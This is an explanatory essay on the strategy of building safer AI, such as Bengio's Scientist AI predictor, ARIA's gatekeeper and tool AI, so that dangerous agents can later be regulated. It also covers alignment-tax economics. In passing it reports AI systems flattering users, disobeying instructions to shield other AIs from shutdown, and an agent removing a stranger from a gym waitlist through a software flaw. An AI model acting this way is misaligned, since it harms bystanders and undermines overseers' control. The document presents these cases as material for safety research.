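# Building safer AI first so that dangerous AI can be regulated: the strategy's assumptions and its record in other technologies

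## What the strategy is and who proposes it

AI safety researchers study how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, including the loss of human control over them. Most of their plans aim to restrict dangerous AI or repair it, but some researchers propose to replace it. Their plan is to first make a safer kind of AI good enough to win customers, then ban or restrict the dangerous kind once few people still need it. They argue that legislators are unlikely to ban something that millions of voters and several of the largest companies depend on, and would find it much easier to do so once a good replacement is on sale.

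The strategy could also apply to petrol or refrigerators, so the first two terms here are defined for any technology. A safer product does the same job as a harmful technology with much less harm. The dangerous version is the existing technology that the safer product would replace. An AI system is safe by design if its safety comes from how engineers built it rather than from filters or checks added afterwards. An agent is an AI system that pursues goals by taking actions over many steps. A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. For most supporters of the strategy, the dangerous version is a frontier model that acts as an agent.

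Much of the difficulty comes from external harm, which falls on people other than the buyer and seller and so is not reflected in the price. A driver who bought leaded petrol, for example, did not pay for the harm to other people who breathed in the lead. Such buyers have little selfish reason to pay more for a safer product, because most of the benefit goes to strangers.

The alignment tax is the extra cost or lost capability of a safer AI system compared with the best system that is less safe. If a safer coding assistant finishes nine jobs in the time its rival needs for ten, the tax is a tenth of the output. There is a general argument that the tax never quite reaches zero. For almost any goal and any agent that achieves it safely, some other agent could probably achieve more of it by ignoring safety, since a safety requirement only rules options out. But that argument concerns the best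 agents anyone could conceivably build. Products on sale fall well short of that, so a safer design could lead the market for years if it also used better technology.

### The seven links

The plan works only if seven things are true.

1. Someone can build the safer product.
2. It is cheap enough, which for AI means a small alignment tax.
3. Buyers choose it. A low price may not be sufficient, since changing suppliers takes effort and people keep what they know.
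4. It displaces the dangerous version. The measure here is the displacement rate: how many units of the dangerous version disappear for each unit of the safer product sold. At a rate of one, every sale removes a dangerous unit. At zero, the safer product has only enlarged the market.
5. Its success wins support for a rule against the dangerous version.
6. Few dangerous users remain once the rule is in force, and those few cannot do enormous damage. Open-weight models make this hard to take for granted, because anyone can download their trained parameters, run them and alter them, and no regulator can call the copies back.
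7. All of this happens in time, before the dangerous version has done the harm.

Each link can fail while the other six hold. A company might sell a cheap, safe and popular system to customers who go on using the dangerous one beside it. Or the safer system might take over nearly the whole market while a handful of people with the old kind can still cause a catastrophe. If each link had a 90 per cent chance of holding, independently of the rest, all seven would hold a little less than half the time. At 80 per cent each, they would all hold about one time in five. But the links are not independent, since a very cheap safer product would help with buyers, displacement and politics all at once. These figures are therefore probably too low for a good product and too high for a mediocre one.

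### Three versions

Defenders of the strategy do not always have the same plan in mind. In the strong version, the safer product is at least as good as the dangerous one, so customers move to it for ordinary reasons and the law only has to remove the dangerous products that remain. This version depends almost entirely on the alignment tax being zero or close to it.

In the middle version, the safer product can be slightly worse than the dangerous one, and the law makes up for the difference. This is easier for engineers but harder for politicians, who must act while the dangerous product still has an advantage and some of its users stand to lose.

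In the weak version of the strategy, the safer product is a fallback that AI laboratories can switch to when warning signs appear in the systems they already run. It does not need to have customers yet. Abram Demski, who researches the mathematical theory of agents, described this version in 2025.

The clearest official statement of the strategy comes from Safeguarded AI, a programme run by Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public funder of high-risk research. David Dalrymple (2024) set out the programme's first thesis in *Safeguarded AI*. He wanted frontier AI to operate only inside larger systems that give quantitative safety guarantees, with a "gatekeeper" to keep each autonomous agent within agreed limits. The programme aimed to convince scientists worldwide that this path was feasible, that it could lead to an adequate defence against rogue AI within fifteen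 years, and that it would yield more than 5 per cent of the value of unconstrained AI along the way. Dalrymple argued that such a consensus would change the main players' incentives, "enabling players to agree to follow this pathway".

Dalrymple backed this with a simplified model from game theory, using figures he assumed for illustration rather than measured. He supposed that people currently expect the safe path to take 30 years and deliver 3 per cent of the economic value. In the model, those expectations produce deadlock, where the players do not even want an agreement. With a shorter wait and a larger payoff, they enter a prisoner's dilemma, where an agreement would benefit everyone but each player gains by breaking it. A stag hunt is better still, because each player does best by cooperating as long as the others do. Dalrymple supposed that a successful programme would move expectations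 to 13 years and 6 per cent, and the reality to 10 years and 20 per cent, both of which fall within the stag hunt.

The 5 per cent is surprising because a product worth a twentieth of its rival does not win a market on merit. This is therefore the middle version of the strategy, with a very wide gap that an agreement among the players has to close. Dalrymple still considered ordinary buyers, and he organised the programme around three doubts that he hoped to refute: that nobody can formally specify what safety means in the real world, that training an AI system to meet such a specification would not be competitive, and that the economy would adopt mainstream AI anyway. These correspond closely to the links about building the product, its cost and its buyers. In *Safeguarded AI*, the second thesis of May 2026, Nora Ammann summed up the original goal as a consensus that "powerful AI should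 only deploy through verifiable 'gatekeeper' frameworks". The programme has since turned away from that goal.

The best-known proposal from outside government comes from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which he wrote with the Safe Artificial Intelligence For Humanity team, objects to the leading companies' push towards generalist agents. It proposes "Scientist AI", a system that is not an agent, as a safer foundation for superintelligence.

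### The forum exchange of 2025

The sharpest argument over the strategy took place in an online forum for AI safety researchers. Demski drew two priorities from a podcast interview of 3 April 2025, *2027 Intelligence Explosion* (2025), on Metacast, in which Scott Alexander and Daniel Kokotajlo went month by month through a scenario of very rapid AI progress. One was to develop safer AI technology so that frontier laboratories would have an alternative. A laboratory with only one kind of product has a lot to lose by taking signs of misalignment (goals that differ from what its developers intended) seriously, and it has less to lose if it has an alternative. Demski saw several ways to develop one, including making small changes to current generative AI, implementing an existing theory called infra-Bayesianism on a large scale, and starting from scratch. He suggested taking the existing demonstrations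 of unsafe behaviour and building a counter-demonstration that does better on several of the same measures without gaming them. His other priority was to make AI less like an agent and more like a tool that helps people express their own thoughts.

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, doubted that anyone could make a different paradigm competitive enough. He thought it would be very hard to steer the eventual paradigm towards something quite different and safer, and that other approaches would help substantially and were more likely to be doable. He did not assume that powerful AI would come from the most basic extension of current methods.

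Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel agreed, and asked whether humanity had ever deliberately steered towards a technology that was safer but significantly less competitive. He then criticized a broader pattern of thinking, which he called "Steering Towards Safe Paradigms". When a technology harms the public but greatly benefits its users, one could reduce the harm, add safeguards, or ban or govern the technology. Advocates of steering prefer to develop a fundamentally different technology that does the same job without the harm but is slightly less competitive. Gietelink Oldenziel thought that they overestimate how much influence individuals, governments or society have over the course of technology, and that the idea appeals partly because it is pleasant to believe. He thought it could even do net harm by drawing effort away from duller measures that work.

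His most useful contribution was to distinguish deliberate steering from a better product that would have come anyway. Plastic billiard balls replaced ivory ones and so spared elephants. As he recalled, concern for elephants was part of the reason for developing them, but plastic was also far cheaper, and he credited the market with the result. Every supposed success of the strategy can be tested by asking whether the safer product would have arrived and replaced the harmful one without anyone trying to prevent the harm. He put the burden of proof on those who credit policy, and guessed that subsidies usually matter little compared with general technical progress. He and Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum, disagreed over whether solar power passes the test.

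The critique does not apply equally to the three versions. Its "slightly less competitive" technology belongs to the middle version. Plastic billiard balls, which replaced ivory ones, are an example of the strong version coming true by itself, which leaves a strategist nothing to do except perhaps speed up the change. Demski's fallback partly escapes the objection because it depends on a laboratory being worried rather than on winning a market. But a worried laboratory that switches alone to a weaker system may still lose customers to one that does not. Gietelink Oldenziel held that deploying an existing competitive technology, such as nuclear fission, or mitigating a harm directly, as with geoengineering, has a far better record of solving problems. These alternatives are open to question too, since neither has yet solved climate change.

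Several participants answered the historical question, and one gave explosives and medicines as examples. Early industrial chemists had only one or two ways to make an explosive, and desperate armies used unstable ones, accepting that some of their own soldiers would die. Later chemists had many compounds to choose from and found some that were stable and effective. Medicines similarly progressed from drugs worth taking only when near death to drugs with few side effects. This participant expected the same of AI if people could keep experimenting after the first design, but called AI a trapdoor because a bad enough failure leaves no second attempt.

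Explosives and medicines are weaker evidence than they look. An unstable shell can kill the soldiers who use it, and a bad drug harms the patient who takes it, so the buyer has good reason to switch. Gietelink Oldenziel had asked about public harm and private gain. The same participant conceded that individuals, not humanity, had made those choices, and added a second list of things whole societies had rejected, which included human cloning and, once their harm was well known, asbestos, leaded petrol and CFCs, the refrigerants that damage the ozone layer. Leaded petrol and CFCs mostly harmed third parties, so they are much closer to the case at issue.

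Other replies pointed to ordinary safety regulation. Almost every product on sale meets standards that make it more expensive, so in this broad sense governments routinely choose safety over competitiveness. One of these participants argued that the open question is whether governments would accept that trade for AI, which requires them to believe in the risk, believe that the measure would help, and have a viable substitute in time. Another suggested that some firms could develop the safer version early and wait for the dangerous one to become hard to control or run into regulation. In reply, Gietelink Oldenziel narrowed his question to technologies that were purposely developed against a public harm, used a different design principle, and were slightly less competitive but still able to take over. One commenter thought the approach could work but was a less efficient use of effort than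 mitigation, safeguards or governance.

Demski answered that AI leaves less room for speculation about whether money matters. Researchers know roughly what a training run of a given size costs, so the problem is raising the money, and a strong enough safety case against the competition might do that. Demski seems right about the cost of trying, but this doesn't resolve Greenblatt's doubt, because a well-funded training run can still produce an inferior model.

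The participants also disagreed about how much time remained before human-level general AI. One saw a more than 80 per cent chance that language models with some additions would reach it within about five years, and thought new technology would come too late unless something slowed development of the existing kind. Vanessa Kosoy, who develops infra-Bayesianism, thought it more likely than not that more than fifteen years remained. Another participant argued that even unfinished research would be useful, because future AI systems could complete it. The reply was that a laboratory looking for a fallback needs an alternative that is almost ready to use, and a few ideas for an AI to elaborate are far from that.

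### The rival plans

Most people who reject the strategy favour one of two others. Some would regulate first, through a pause or a technology-forcing rule, which requires a result that no product on sale can yet deliver at an acceptable price. Dai argues in *Wei Dai's Shortform* that researchers may be unable to solve alignment in time without a long pause. Others would keep the existing models and make them safer through testing and added safeguards. Dalrymple thought this approach had incremental benefits but was unreliable, because a model that passes a finite set of test questions may still fail on one outside it.

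There is no sharp line between a new, safer product and a safer version of the existing one. Demski's list of routes began with small changes to current systems. A participant in the 2025 exchange argued that any form of infra-Bayesianism able to compete with language models would probably end up as a change to how developers train those models or to the software around them. Kosoy, whose theory it is, did not consider a safer language-model agent a viable route and wanted a proper theory of agents first.

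## What the safer AI would be

The strategy begins with someone building a safer product, and researchers have proposed several very different ones. Some would replace today's AI agents. Others would run alongside them as a safety device, which may make a dangerous agent less dangerous but leaves it in use.

Bengio is developing Scientist AI at LawZero, a non-profit he founded in Montreal. In an interview with the careers charity 80,000 Hours, recorded in April 2026, he agreed that a safer product would make regulation much easier. He said AI companies take excessive risks because they do not know how to stay competitive while giving strong guarantees of safety. He would still want a law once they knew how, because some companies would choose the dangerous way anyway.

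### Why Bengio wants an AI without goals

Bengio's *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* traces these behaviours to both stages of language-model training. In the first stage, models learn to imitate human writing. People write in pursuit of goals, so models pick up those goals along with the writing. In the second stage, developers use reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error in which behaviour becomes more likely when it earns a reward. The resulting systems act as though more rewards were coming, and staying in operation or gaining control is useful for almost any goal. When the reward is human approval, models often earn more of it by flattering people than by telling them the truth.

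Bengio told 80,000 Hours that imitation is still a big part of the problem. He pointed to experiments in which AI systems disobeyed instructions in order to protect other AI systems from shutdown. It is hard to see how that would help a system earn its own rewards, but protecting others like oneself is very human behavior.

Lu and Bengio (2026) give an example in *AI Safety* of an agent pursuing a goal too far. An Australian man asked an agent whether it could move him up from fourth place on the waiting list for a gym class. The agent found that the booking software did not check who was cancelling a reservation, and it tested this flaw by removing the first person on the list. The man had not asked for that, and the agent could not undo it.

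Companies respond to such failures with more training and monitoring. Bengio compares this to a game of cat and mouse in which the mouse keeps growing. He says nobody can give strong assurance that the companies will win, though he doesn't claim that they must lose. His alternative is a system that predicts what will happen but has no stake in the outcome.

### From text to prediction

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes the design in detail. It starts with labels on the training data. Most text becomes a record that somebody said something, with its source and date. Only direct measurements, program outputs and proven statements count as observed facts. When the Flat Earth Society's website states that the Earth is constantly accelerating upwards, the data record only that the society made this claim in 2025. The claim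 itself is a hypothesis, and a good predictor would give it almost no probability because it fits badly with everything else.

The predictor takes a statement and a context, and returns the probability that the statement is true. Its target is the Bayesian posterior. To calculate this, one would start with a very broad set of possible explanations of the world, favour the simpler ones, and then give more weight to those that best account for the data. Nobody can do the calculation exactly, so developers train a neural network to approximate it. An ordinary language model is instead trained to produce text that a person would probably write next or that a human rater would like to read.

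Few statements about history, psychology or politics count as observed facts, so the predictor might learn a lot about what people say on these subjects and little about what is true. To prevent this, the design includes a second trained component, the Explainer, which proposes unobserved statements that might account for the data. Whenever someone claims X, the Explainer must include "X is true" among the possible explanations. The predictor must then assign a probability to X itself, alongside other explanations such as a false belief that the speaker shares with a group. Bengio and colleagues assume that true claims will usually receive a higher probability than the alternatives, because one fact can explain many separate remarks, but they leave this assumption for experiments to check.

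The most distinctive rule is that developers train the predictor on a fixed set of data and may not reward it, penalise it or choose between versions of it because of what happens after someone uses its answers. Bengio and colleagues call this consequence-invariant training. The predictor can still learn to forecast the effects of actions, including the effects of its own forecasts. If developers later observe those effects, they can add them to the data for a new training run as ordinary observations.

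Bengio and colleagues illustrate the idea with a counter that starts at zero and moves one step left or right each turn. The published forecast influences each step. A forecaster with the goal of moving the counter to ten could push right whenever the counter was below ten and left whenever it was above. A consequence-invariant forecaster cannot do this because it must treat mirror-image futures alike, so any pull towards ten would come with an equal pull towards minus ten. However, zero is its own mirror image, so the condition does not stop a forecaster from steering the counter towards zero. They also do not analyse how many harmful goals in the real world have a suitable mirror image. They apply the condition to the training process rather than to each predictor it produces, because a half-trained predictor will make lopsided errors anyway.

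Self-fulfilling forecasts raise a related problem. Suppose depositors would panic if they read that their bank will fail, and stay calm if they read that it will survive. Either forecast would come true if they read it, so the choice of forecast determines whether the bank fails. The design leaves this choice to the scaffold, the ordinary software around the predictor. The scaffold must follow explicit rules that people can audit, such as choosing the forecast with less predicted harm.

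### One query, step by step

Lu and Bengio use the example of an agent that proposes to install a software patch. Suppose the agent works for a hospital and the harm to avoid is the appointment system failing within a week. The numbers in this example are invented.

The supplier has announced that the patch is safe, but the labelling system records only that the supplier said so on a certain date. The hospital's own logs, which show how often the appointment system has failed, count as facts.

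The scaffold now queries the predictor for the probability of a failure if the agent installs the patch. The Explainer proposes the statement "the patch is compatible with the hospital's database", which would help settle the question. The predictor gives this statement a probability of 95 per cent. It puts the risk of failure at 1 per cent if the statement is true and 21 per cent if it is false, which gives a weighted average of 2 per cent. It also estimates a risk of 1 per cent if the agent does nothing.

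The guardrail compares the two risks. It consists of the same predictor, used to estimate harm, and a rule for blocking actions. The rule uses log-odds, the logarithm of the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not. On this scale, a rise from 1 to 2 per cent counts about as much as a rise from 10 to 18 per cent, because the odds roughly double both times. Installing the patch would raise the log-odds of failure by 0.70. If the hospital has set the threshold at 0.5, the guardrail blocks the installation.

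The scaffold could then order a trial on a copy of the system. If the trial succeeds, the scaffold includes the result as evidence in the next query, and the predictor might assign a 99 per cent probability to the patch being compatible. The risk of failure falls to 1.2 per cent and the rise in log-odds is only 0.18, so the guardrail lets the agent proceed. The predictor never receives a reward for getting the patch installed or for keeping it out.

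A hospital that declines a security patch may leave itself open to attack. Bengio and colleagues assume that withholding an answer is the cautious choice, but they acknowledge that cases where inaction carries its own risk need a separate analysis.

### The safety bound

A careful training process could still produce a dangerous predictor by accident. The main result of Bengio and colleagues, Theorem 5.26, puts a limit on the probability of this. They call a predictor dangerous if using it, even behind its guardrail, would raise the log-odds of a specified harm by more than a chosen amount, compared with a system that never answers. The theorem then states:

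probability that training produces a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

If networks with random settings, before any training, were sorted into narrow bands by their loss, a score for how far their predictions are from the Bayesian target, R would be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band. C is the largest factor by which training can increase the share within a band. If R were one in a trillion and C were a thousand, the probability of a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a billion. This limit applies at every step of training, so it also covers a predictor that might be dangerous partway through training and safe later.

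The proof takes only a few lines of algebra once one assumes that C is finite. The result is reassuring only if R and C are small enough, and nobody can calculate either in practice.

The case for a small R is that serious harm requires many coordinated mistakes. Bengio and colleagues imagine the predictor as a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. To cause severe harm to 100 initially healthy users, it might have to misjudge 100 critical messages for each user, always in the same direction. If 1 per cent of predictors made each mistake, and the mistakes were independent, only one predictor in 10<sup>20,000</sup> would make all 10,000. The figure is meant to give a sense of scale, and the theorem does not rely on independence.

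The mistakes would probably not be independent, though. A predictor that consistently underestimated the danger of emotional dependence could make all 10,000 mistakes for that one reason, which seems far more likely than 10,000 separate accidents. Bengio and colleagues recognise the general problem. Their estimate of rarity can fail if the harmful errors coincide with errors that the training process barely penalises, and researchers would have to find out whether they do.

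C may be small because a dangerous predictor would have to make the particular mistakes that cause harm while staying accurate enough to keep its loss low, and nothing in training steers it towards those mistakes. C could still be larger if some feature that training favours happens to be linked to danger.

The argument also requires that the data and the starting assumptions about the world not be chosen to steer the predictor towards some outcome. The ideal predictor must also be safe behind its guardrail, since otherwise successful training would lead to a dangerous system. Blocking individual risky answers does not guarantee this, because the small risks from many allowed answers could add up to a large one.

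Researchers could test part of this by training many predictors and looking for dangerous ones within a narrow band of loss. Finding many would refute the claim about R, but a fruitless search would not confirm it, because the dangerous predictors might be too rare or too well hidden to find.

Bengio was more confident in the interview with 80,000 Hours, three months before the paper's July version. He said the chance that the system would achieve a difficult and harmful goal of its own accord was "astronomically" small. His method for guaranteeing this included adding random noise during training, but the paper still leaves the effect of such noise on C to future work.

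### What the guarantee leaves out

The theorem concerns harm from hidden goals, or something that looks like them, inside the predictor. Bengio and colleagues exclude harm from people misusing an honest predictor and from honest, uncoordinated mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. One badly wrong answer can therefore cause a disaster without contradicting the theorem.

They have no finished algorithm for labelling the data either, only a specification of what the labelling must achieve. This is a large gap, because the distinction between claims and facts is supposed to keep the predictor from imitating people. An automatic system would have to apply that distinction to roughly all the text that companies now use to train language models. Rare errors may be tolerable if the predictor treats doubtful records with caution, but an attack on the labelling system could do more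 damage.

The guarantee also doesn't cover hostile queries, deliberately poisoned data or groups of interacting predictors. It leaves out part of the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, which is getting a model to report what it has internally worked out. The Explainer has to put its reasoning into sentences, which helps, but the network could contain information that never appears in them.

Someone must also define the harm. The definition can be in ordinary language. If it has several plausible meanings, the guardrail should take the dangerous ones into account. Bengio and colleagues do not claim to have the right definition, and they say that one good enough to withstand determined optimisation would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself.

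### Turning the predictor into an agent

Scientist AI could be added to today's agents as a guardrail. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* describes this as the system's first job, in which it would monitor models such as Claude and Gemini and block actions that are too risky. To replace those models, it would have to act as an agent itself.

In outline, turning the predictor into an agent is simple. A scaffold lists possible actions and has the predictor estimate how likely each one is to achieve the user's goal while also meeting a safety goal. It then takes the best action and repeats the process. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio for 80,000 Hours, pointed out that critics had once objected to the plan because anyone could turn a supposedly harmless predictor into an agent this way.

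Bengio replied that he would keep the safety properties during the conversion by training a single network as agent and guardrail together. A separately trained agent could learn where the guardrail makes mistakes and exploit them, much as people find prompts that defeat a chatbot's safety training. The single network would answer questions about which action to take and about how harmful an action might be. It would also estimate how reliable its answers were, and training would keep the agent away from actions where the guardrail's answers were uncertain.

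He said that the same kind of mathematics gives this agent, which could replace existing agents, the same kind of guarantee. That guarantee has not been published yet. The published theorem applies, on its assumptions, only to the product that would be added to existing agents. Bengio and colleagues leave the design of a full agent to later work, and they warn that training the predictor through its own interactions with the world would bring back the pressure they want to remove.

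### Cost, capability and tests

Bengio claims that Scientist AI need not cost more than an ordinary model. Developers could keep the same kinds of neural network, the same basic training method and much the same text. They would change the training objective and the format of the data. Any improvement companies make to memory or network design would carry over to Scientist AI. He told 80,000 Hours that he did not expect the cost to be "really significantly different".

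A Scientist AI that monitors an ordinary model, rather than replacing it, would roughly double the computing needed, because developers would have to train both. Bengio accepted this estimate but thought the monitor could use less computing than the model it watches, because it specialises in predicting harm. A smaller monitor brings back the danger that a cleverer model will outwit it.

Bengio also suggests that the system might be more capable. According to Wiblin's summary of the interview, Bengio expects a model that learns the causes behind its data to cope better with unfamiliar situations, where neural networks have long been weak. Wiblin doubted this, since companies would presumably invest in a method that made their models better. Bengio answered that he had not yet published the mathematics, and that companies under fierce competition concentrate on small improvements to their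 existing methods. Both points were plausible in April 2026, but the first is somewhat weaker now that the mathematics is public.

Bengio and colleagues give a theoretical reason to think the design loses nothing essential. A predictor that approximates its target well would contain the information needed to predict the next word, so in principle one could recover an ordinary language model from it. They say they have not verified this with current training methods.

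Evidence about the predictor is still missing. Only one of the three papers on LawZero's research page reports experiments, and those used existing language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. The researchers disturbed the models' internal activity and found that the models could often identify which sentence had been affected. This result is relevant to whether a model could detect that it is in training, but it does not measure how well Scientist AI works.

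To test its approach, LawZero plans to train small models from scratch with the new objective and compare them with ordinary models of the same size trained on the same data. It also plans to adapt existing open-weight models, which is faster but gives up the mathematical guarantee. In July 2026, LawZero announced a donation of computing power from the chipmaker Nvidia for training and evaluating core components at scale (LawZero 2026). Be Giant reported in November that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027.

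Experiments on other systems suggest some caution about predictive guardrails. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) examines guardrails that forecast whether an agent's next action will lead to a risky state. Giving the forecasts more influence did not steadily make the agent safer. The benefit varied between models and environments, and the guardrail could reduce the number of tasks completed while using substantially more computing. Scientist AI was not among the systems tested, and Bengio could fairly reply that its forecasts should be more trustworthy. But even good forecasts from an honest predictor may not reach the agent in a form that improves its behaviour.

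### The gatekeeper

The original plan for Safeguarded AI was to make AI safe through mathematical proof. For example, an electricity company might want an AI system to control its grid. Engineers, with help from AI, would first write a world model, a mathematical description of supply, demand and how lines can fail. They would then write a specification of what the controller must achieve, such as keeping the chance of a major blackout below one in a million each year.

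A powerful AI system designs the controller and produces a proof certificate, a formal argument that the controller meets the specification in the world model. A much simpler program checks the proof line by line. If the check fails, the company does not use the controller. Nobody has to trust the AI system that wrote the proof, because a false proof would not pass. While the controller runs, a monitor watches for signs that the real grid no longer behaves like the model and can switch to a simpler backup.

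The company still has to trust the world model and the specification. If the engineers forgot about cyberattacks, the proof holds only if none occur. Bengio thinks this problem rules out much of what people want from AI. He told 80,000 Hours that it is "essentially impossible" to write a formula for harm when people and society are involved. Scientist AI doesn't need such a formula because it estimates harm in ordinary language.

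He also contrasted his own approach with designs that promise a 100 per cent guarantee, but that description is less fair to Dalrymple, whose quantitative guarantees can be probabilities. One advantage of the gatekeeper is that an outsider can check a proof about a particular controller, whereas nobody can check the two numbers that Scientist AI's guarantee depends on. The gatekeeper looks like the stronger design for a power grid, where engineers already have good models, but it is hard to imagine what the specification for a general office assistant would contain.

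The gatekeeper would partly add to frontier models and partly replace them. A frontier model still does the difficult work inside the system, so the dangerous technology still exists. But customers would receive a controller with a checked proof instead of direct access to a general-purpose agent.

### Tool AI

The physicists Anthony Aguirre and Max Tegmark helped found the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies. They favour what they call tool AI. Aguirre thinks the most dangerous systems are those that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. A tool lacks at least one of these or has it only weakly. AlphaFold is far better than people at predicting the shapes of proteins but does nothing else. A driverless car is autonomous but can only drive. A chatbot that answers questions but takes no actions can be both general and intelligent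 without being autonomous.

Tool AI is a category of products that includes Scientist AI in its basic form. LawZero describes agency in similar terms, as a combination of intelligence, goal-directedness and the means to affect the world, and wants to increase intelligence while limiting the other two.

Tools would replace general agents, usually with several narrower products for different jobs. Many are already on sale, so they can clearly be built. The harder problem is to stop them from becoming agents. A programmer can put a question-answering model in a loop, ask it what to do next and connect the answers to a computer, as Bengio proposes to do with his predictor. This achieves little with a narrow tool such as AlphaFold, but it may give a general and intelligent tool most of the autonomy it lacks. A law that protected tool AI would therefore have to cover the surrounding software as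 well as the model.

### The demand for agents

Many customers want AI that does the work, so a system that only advises them may be a poor substitute. One commenter on Wiblin's summary of the interview imagined two armies with superintelligent AI, one whose system tells soldiers where to aim and one whose system fires the gun itself. A business that asks an AI for advice would face the same disadvantage against one staffed entirely by AI. On this view, a predictor would be at a disadvantage against an agent even if it knew just as much about the world.

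Adding the guardrail to existing agents answers the objection most easily, because customers keep the agents they want. But it leaves the dangerous version in place and could even help companies sell riskier agents. At best, it gives the strategy more time, which is how Bengio presents it.

Bengio and colleagues' more ambitious answer is that the predictor can remain free of goals while the system around it searches databases, runs programs and takes actions under explicit rules. If that works, the comparison with the two armies fails, because the safer system can act too. The commenter knew that Bengio hoped to build an agent but doubted that it could keep up without direct reinforcement learning. This doubt is the strongest part of the objection, because companies train their agents by letting them attempt tasks and rewarding success, and the design forbids training the predictor that way.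 Bengio and colleagues expect the predictor to learn how tools behave from records of past use, but they have not shown that this would produce an agent as skilful as one with extensive practice.

Another commenter would have governments ban superintelligent AI first, so that developers could settle on Scientist AI without having to outcompete unrestricted agents. The two commenters then discussed a slightly superhuman predictor that people could ask whether a plan for building superintelligence would end in disaster. The commenter who had raised the armies thought that honest answers would make the world much safer, provided that someone restrained the more dangerous approaches. The other replied that, without such restraint, many people would never ask, and some would go ahead even after hearing that the plan had an 88.5 per cent chance of failure, because they feared more reckless rivals.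 In that case, a safer product would need legal restrictions on the more dangerous approaches before it had won many customers.

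## What safety costs in performance and price

Whether a safer AI could win customers without help from the law depends largely on how far it falls behind less safe rivals. Researchers measure this gap, called the alignment tax, in several ways, and figures from different studies are often hard to compare.

### Three ways to measure the tax

The simplest measure of the tax is the score a model loses at equal cost. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines it as the drop in a model's results on general tests after safety training. This drop is easy to measure but hard to interpret, because two points may be trivial on one test and a year's progress on another.

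Another measure is the extra cost of reaching the same score, which a customer can compare with a budget. The last is lag, which is how many months ago the less safe system offered the same performance at the same price. Lag is probably the most useful of these measures to a laboratory deciding whether to switch.

All three leave out the work of adopting a safety method. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which proposes adding synthetic text to the training data to make models better behaved, counts this work as part of the tax. Even a method that loses no points may go unused if engineers have to rebuild their training system around it. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) concludes that existing studies cover different parts of the trade-off, and researchers should measure safety and usefulness together rather than assume that one must reduce the other.

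### Turning cost into months

If we know how fast AI prices fall, we can convert the extra cost of safety into a time lag. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026), who work with the research group Epoch AI, tracked the lowest cost of reaching given scores on five tests of mathematics, science and games. They found that this cost falls about 13-fold a year.

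Suppose a safer system costs *k* times as much as its rival for the same score. The rival's own price *t* years ago was 13<sup>*t*</sup> times what it is today. The lag is the value of *t* at which these are equal, so:

lag in years = ln *k* / ln 13

A safer system that costs 3 times as much is therefore only about 5 months behind, and one that costs 10 times as much is only about 11 months behind.

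The conversion is rough because the price of a given score falls more slowly over time. Roodman and Bye found that it falls at a rate of 75-fold a year when the score is new and 4.7-fold a year two years later. The table gives the lag in months at each rate.

| Extra cost of the safer system | Price falls 75-fold a year | 13-fold | 4.7-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| 3 times | 3 | 5 | 9 |
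| 10 times | 6 | 11 | 18 |
| 100 times | 13 | 22 | 36 |

The estimated lag also depends on the test. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites estimates that the price of a given level of performance falls 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics test and 3.23-fold on another. If safety tripled the price, the lag would be 4 months by the first estimate and 11 by the second. One reader of Roodman and Bye's article also objected that finished work costs more than a test answer, since it includes retries, checking and a person's approval. If the cost of finished work falls more slowly, which seems likely, the lag in real use is longer.

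The lag stays constant only if the safer system improves at the same rate as its rival. If the rival's price falls 13-fold a year and the safer system's falls only 10-fold, a threefold price gap grows to more than sixfold after three years. The lag grows from 5 months to about 9 over the same period. A modified version of an ordinary model would probably keep pace because it benefits from the same chips and engineering. Bengio expects Scientist AI to inherit those improvements too, but a design that departs further from current methods might not.

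### Safety that buyers want

Some safety work makes a product better for its buyers. The classic example is InstructGPT, which Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). People wrote example answers and ranked the system's own attempts. A second model learned to predict those rankings, and further training used its predictions as the reward. People preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The InstructGPT models were also more truthful and produced less toxic text.

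The training made the models far more attractive to users but lowered scores on several public tests, including reading comprehension and translation. The researchers recovered most of the loss by mixing ordinary text back into the training.

A recent example is Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in October 2026. Constantin (2026) reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the share of false claims on Moonshot's own stress test fell from 23.4 per cent for the previous model to 8.3 per cent. Anyone who uses the model for financial analysis has a self-interested reason to want fewer false claims.

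Reliability and obedience are in this fortunate category. Other safety measures remove something buyers would pay for, such as autonomy or a dual-use skill (one with both harmless and harmful applications). Ordinary tests may miss this loss. A system that only answers questions could match its rivals on every science exam and still be useless to a company that wants software written overnight. The measurements below don't include the value of autonomy, which Scientist AI in its basic form and many kinds of tool AI lack. How much customers will pay for either kind of safety is a separate question.

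### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of training

The best measurements concern dual-use knowledge. Developers can remove dangerous material from the text before a model learns from it, which makes the model safe by design in one narrow respect. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on text without material related to biological weapons. Their filter first looked for suspicious terms. One version discarded every document containing at least two of them, about one in twelve. In another, a small language model reviewed the suspicious documents in the data for the last stage of training and put back those that seemed harmless.

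The filtering used less than 1 per cent of the computing needed for training. If that were the only added cost and the price rose to cover it in full, the lag would be under two days. The researchers found no loss of unrelated abilities on standard tests. The filtered models also resisted attempts to teach them the missing material through 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens, the short pieces of text that models process. Safeguards added after training failed more than ten times sooner.

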